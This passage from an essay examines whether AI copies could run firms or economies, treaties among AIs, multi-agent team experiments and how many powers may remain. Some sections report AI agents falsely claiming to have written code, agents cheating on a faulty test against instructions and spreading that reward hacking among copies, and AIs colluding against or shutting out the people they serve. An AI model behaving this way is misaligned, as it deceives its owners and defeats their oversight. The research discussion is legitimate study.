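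### Peace among powers, and people's place in it

If AIs could enforce treaties, several powers might coexist without one ruler over them all. Assadi worries about an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world into a state that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming may be a precedent. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farming societies displaced the others. Assadi argues that a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent such a future.

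As an illustration, suppose there is a 0.7 chance of no world government, a 0.6 chance that there is then no strong coordination either, and a 0.8 chance that, without both, there is also no strong defensive advantage. If competition always wins when all three are missing, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.34. If enforceable treaties cut the 0.6 to 0.2, that minimum falls to about 0.11. Assadi thinks it is too early to be very confident that future technology will favour transparency over deception.

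But a peace among AIs might not include people. In a comment on Dai's post, Kokotajlo imagined a Native American prophet who advises his people to register as a nation, sign treaties with the Europeans and rely on the balance of power among them. The advice would have been disastrous, as the partition of Africa suggests, even if the Europeans had kept fighting each other. By this analogy, AIs could shut people out without a lasting peace among themselves.

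The analogy is imperfect because Native Americans did not build the Europeans or start out as their employers. In a later exchange about a similar comparison with horses, Kokotajlo argued that building the AIs helps people only if they use the opportunity to align them or limit their abilities.

Whether people could join these agreements would also depend on the form the agreements take. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has predicted that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another but not with humanity, partly because humans can't reason reliably about such systems' code. Levine warns that AIs transparent to each other could collude against the people they work for in ways that humans can't detect. People would have little chance of joining an agreement that depends on understanding how the AIs think, but they could join one based on deposits and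 short, readable programs, provided they still had something to offer the AIs.

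## Copies of one AI in firms and markets

Coordination costs could also fall without a merger or a treaty if a company replaced its staff with thousands of copies of one AI. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai argued that such companies could grow much bigger than any today. Dai saw no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of a single AI shouldn't control the whole economy.

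### Why one AI might run everything

The argument starts from economies of scale, the fall in cost per unit as an organisation grows. A carmaker that sells twice as many cars can spread the cost of designing them over twice as many buyers. Dai adds that monopolies in different industries can also gain by merging, because they can then stop overcharging each other.

Suppose one monopoly makes engines for 20 each and another puts them into boats at no further cost. At a price of *P*, customers buy 100 − *P* boats. If the companies are separate, the engine maker does best by charging 60, and the boat maker then sells 20 boats at 80. Their combined profit is 1,200. A merged company would treat an engine as costing 20, sell 40 boats at 60, and make 1,600. The owners and the customers would both be better off.

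Dai argues that companies nevertheless stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Ten employees form 45 pairs who may need to coordinate, and a hundred form 4,950. Much of the cost comes from people having different aims. A department head who wants a bigger budget has a reason to exaggerate what a project needs, so the company has to pay someone to check.

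Copies of one AI that all serve the same chief executive would have no reason to mislead each other. A company's boat division could ask its engine division what an engine really costs and get an honest answer. Almost all the costs of differing aims would disappear, and companies could keep growing. Nobody would have to extract or combine the AI's goals, so this could happen even if merging goals turned out to be impossible.

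Dai expected some governments to anticipate this, nationalise their countries' productive resources and put one AI in control of them, perhaps one loyal to a supreme leader. Countries that refused would fall behind unless they had some other advantage.

Parts of the argument are older. Carl Shulman's paper *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* discusses groups of human minds copied onto computers. Dai pointed out that a company of such minds would face a trade-off, because picking the best mind for each job would give it a mixture of aims. Copies of an AI could probably specialise and still want the same things. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that an AI's parts need not have preferences of their own. This would also help the AI keep secrets, because it would have no disgruntled employees for rivals to bribe.

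### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, debated the argument with Dai in the comments on *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. Shah found it compelling for human-level AIs that do what their owners want, but thought it left out the difficulty of communication. In the large companies where Shah had worked, the problem was that the plan was too big and complex to understand easily, and copies of an AI would have to learn the plan too.

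Suppose each worker in a company adds 100 in value, and coordinating *n* workers costs 0.05*n*². Profit is then highest at 1,000 workers. If four-fifths of the coordination cost comes from differing aims, removing that part leaves 0.01*n*², and the most profitable size rises to 5,000 workers, beyond which growth again reduces profit.

Dai replied that a company could get around this limit by using what Hanson calls the "divisions" model. Each division would run like a separate company, and the chief executive would step in only when coordination offered a clear gain, such as fairer internal prices for engines. Few people or AIs would need to understand the whole plan. Shah answered that competition would no longer determine which divisions survived. Dai pointed out that the company could keep separate accounts and close a division that lost money. This works less well if the division has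 become a monopoly, as Shah had imagined, because the company has nobody else to buy from.

Shah became more convinced that agency costs are the larger problem. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had written that even perfectly matched values are consistent with "quite poor coordination", and Dai could not find out what other factors Hanson had in mind.

They also disagreed about whether governments would let such companies grow. Shah expected competition law to stop them, and worried more about governments that escape their voters' control. Dai thought the law might not apply to mergers between monopolies in different industries, since these don't compete with each other. Dai also argued that countries restrain monopolies partly because monopolies make them poorer. The restraints could weaken once that stopped being true, though domestic fear of concentrated power would remain.

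Shah then asked what countries are competing on, since inefficient ones don't vanish the way bankrupt companies do. Dai answered that they would lose resources and bargaining power, and eventually their say in the long-term future. Dai recalled that many people in the West supported central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake theirs, but conceded that this was also a warning against predicting the future from theory. Shah accepted that military competition would push countries towards centralisation. Without that competition, the argument depends on governments acting on a distant and uncertain advantage, which they rarely do.

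### Cheaper markets or bigger firms

Dai's argument concerns costs inside the firm, but AI could also lower the cost of dealing with outsiders. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents that search, negotiate and sign contracts for people and companies. An agent can collect quotes from hundreds of suppliers at once. Bargaining doesn't keep it from other work, so it can bargain for longer than a person would, or start negotiating a summer rental more than a year ahead. If outside deals become this easy, companies have less reason to do things themselves.

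The savings may be smaller than they look. When every job seeker's agent can write a tailored application at almost no cost, employers receive so many that finding a good candidate gets harder. Sellers may respond to shrewder buyers by making their prices more confusing. Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't.

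Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect AI to favour large organisations. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could gather all the knowledge an economy needs, because much of it is local or hard to put into words. The manager of a café in a chain, for example, knows what the neighbourhood likes. If no one else can use that knowledge, it is better for her to own the café, because she then profits from learning local tastes even if she falls out with head office. AI weakens the case for her ownership by turning her knowledge into data that head office can own, and by letting head office process data from many more cafés.

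Their model gives a condition under which central ownership is sure to create more value. For a chain of *N* similar cafés, of which head office can handle *K*, it is

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Here λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of extra effort, and α is the share of the undirected value that a manager could get without head office. With ten cafés, λ = 1.5 and α = 0.2, the condition holds if head office can handle nine cafés but not if it can handle only eight. Central ownership may still be better when the condition fails, but the model does not guarantee it.

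Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite retail as evidence. In the 1980s, software at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Between 1977 and 2007, the share of US retail sales and jobs in single-shop businesses fell from about half to a third. These changes came long before today's AI, and computers were only one of their causes.

AI can also move knowledge from head office to local managers. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that a chain's head office often holds the expertise that is hardest to copy, such as marketing and managing suppliers, while the local manager follows a manual. An AI that supplied this expertise might let the manager leave the chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge.

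Both effects are plausible, and the result depends on which cost falls further, as Coase saw with the telephone. In the earlier example, the café's costs were 20 a day with an outside bakery and 12 with its own baker. If AI cuts these costs to 6 and 9, the café will buy its pastries. If it cuts them to 10 and 3, the café will keep baking. Coordination gets much cheaper in both cases, but the firm shrinks only in the first. Dai's conclusion therefore holds only if copies reduce costs inside firms more than agents reduce costs between them.

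Nobody has measured both effects in the same economy. Researchers can study the market side with *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents and make payments. They can measure how much customers gain and how easily sellers can manipulate the customers' agents.

### Tests with teams of agents

Experiments with teams of AI agents are more relevant to coordination inside a firm. The agents in a team are often copies of one model working towards a common result, so conflicting interests can't explain most of their difficulties. These experiments directly test Shah's objection that communication would remain costly.

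In *CooperBench* (2026), Khatua, Zhu and colleagues gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same software. The agents could exchange messages but not see each other's code, and they succeeded only if their combined code passed the tests for both features. Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that built both features. In a trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

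The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. This helped them avoid editing the same lines but did not significantly raise their success rate. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported doing so, but the code was missing and its partner had no way to find out. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures and attributed 32% to broken commitments like this one. The largest group, 42%, involved agents that had heard their partner's plan and then worked without accounting for it. A company of such agents would need someone to check their work even if none of them had a motive to lie.

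How much a team of AI agents helps depends heavily on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with similar computing budgets. On financial analysis, where agents could research different questions at the same time, teams with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than single agents. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, agents that worked separately and pooled their results scored 70% lower than single agents. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps, while a team split this work into mostly unnecessary jobs.

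Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, which are now well behind the best. Newer agents do better in teams. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams based on OpenAI's Sol model beat single agents at programming, but cost considerably more to run. When the agents had to wait for one another, the teams took at least 3.5 times as long. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found no reliable difference between a team and a single agent given the same number of calls to the model. Some of the benefit of teams may come from the extra computing rather than from working together.

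The result closest to Dai's question comes from *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), which tested up to 100 agents, all running a fairly small open model, on twelve research and programming tasks. Beyond a certain size, adding members to a team generally helped less than starting another team. On one task, teams of ten did best whether there were 20, 30 or 50 agents in total. There were exceptions, but the pattern suggests that teams of copies also run into limits on size. It also fits Dai's reply to Shah, since a company could grow by adding small teams that rarely need to communicate. Such a company would be more like a group of firms with one owner than a single enormous mind.

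### Whether copies keep the same aims

Dai's argument also assumes that copies keep the same goals as each other and as their owner. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 relevant experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty, so a correct program would fail it. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to pass that test and told them to report the problem if they could not complete the task.

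Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, the agents could open a record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Copies of the same model under the same rule behaved differently because they had seen different work by their teammates.

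Checking the work had a limited effect on cheating. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better, at least before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when given no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

This counts against the assumption that copies stay loyal to their owner more than the assumption that they agree with each other, since the cheating agents agreed very well. In a human company, an employee who notices a fraud may refuse to join in because they have a different conscience or a grudge against the boss. Copies lack that variety, so if one is inclined to misbehave, nearly all of them may be.

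Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The habit of cheating also faded when agents started afresh. On a second problem in the same conversation, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% among the rest. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. An owner could therefore limit the cheating by restarting copies often, but each restart discards some of what they have learned about the job. Vaid tested only programming problems with one faulty test, so the rates may be quite different in other work.

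### How many powers remain

If copies make very large organisations efficient, a few companies or states could end up controlling most of the economy. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how this might happen. Governments desperate for growth and afraid of falling behind their rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to buy up energy, logistics and other industries, and then become partners of the security services. They could punish a country by cutting off its access to AI, which would disrupt it much as a national strike would. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but extreme, and it depends on the leading companies' AI being hard to copy.

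One objection is that differences in ability between AIs will matter far more than coordination costs. If one country's AI gets twice as much from each computer as another's, saving a tenth of the cost of management will hardly affect who wins. This seems right as long as the gap is large. But a large gap also gives everyone a reason to use copies of the best AI, so it could still lead to the same concentration. A stronger objection is that putting a whole economy under one AI requires great confidence that the AI is safe. An AI that obeys one person would also make that person a dictator, which many would resist.

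Whether one power can eliminate the others also depends on timing. In "The Polarity Problem", the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider a leading AI that prepares an attack and a second AI that later prepares a defence. If the attack takes time *A* to prepare, the defence takes *D*, and the second AI starts *L* after the leader, the leader wins if *A* < *L* + *D*. With *A* = 30 days, *D* = 3 and *L* = 15, the defence is ready on day 18, 12 days before the attack, so both powers survive.

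Easier coordination could change this outcome even if it helped both sides equally. Suppose copies working together halve the time needed for both attack and defence. The attack now takes 15 days, while the defence is ready after 16.5 (the 15-day head start plus 1.5 days of work), so the leader wins. The head start matters more because it stays the same length while attack and defence both speed up.

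More rivals make a single winner less likely. An attacker has to defeat all of them, and an AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself than to attack. If economies of scale reduce the number of independent AI developers, this protection weakens, and the gap between the leader and the next developer probably grows.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that people would be safer with several powers than with one. If each AI has a 10% chance of sharing human aims, a single winner has only that chance, whereas about a tenth of a large population of AIs would share them. But this holds only if the AIs' aims are independent. If rival states and companies all ran copies of the same model, either all of the copies would share human aims or none would, and the chance that they did would still be 10%.
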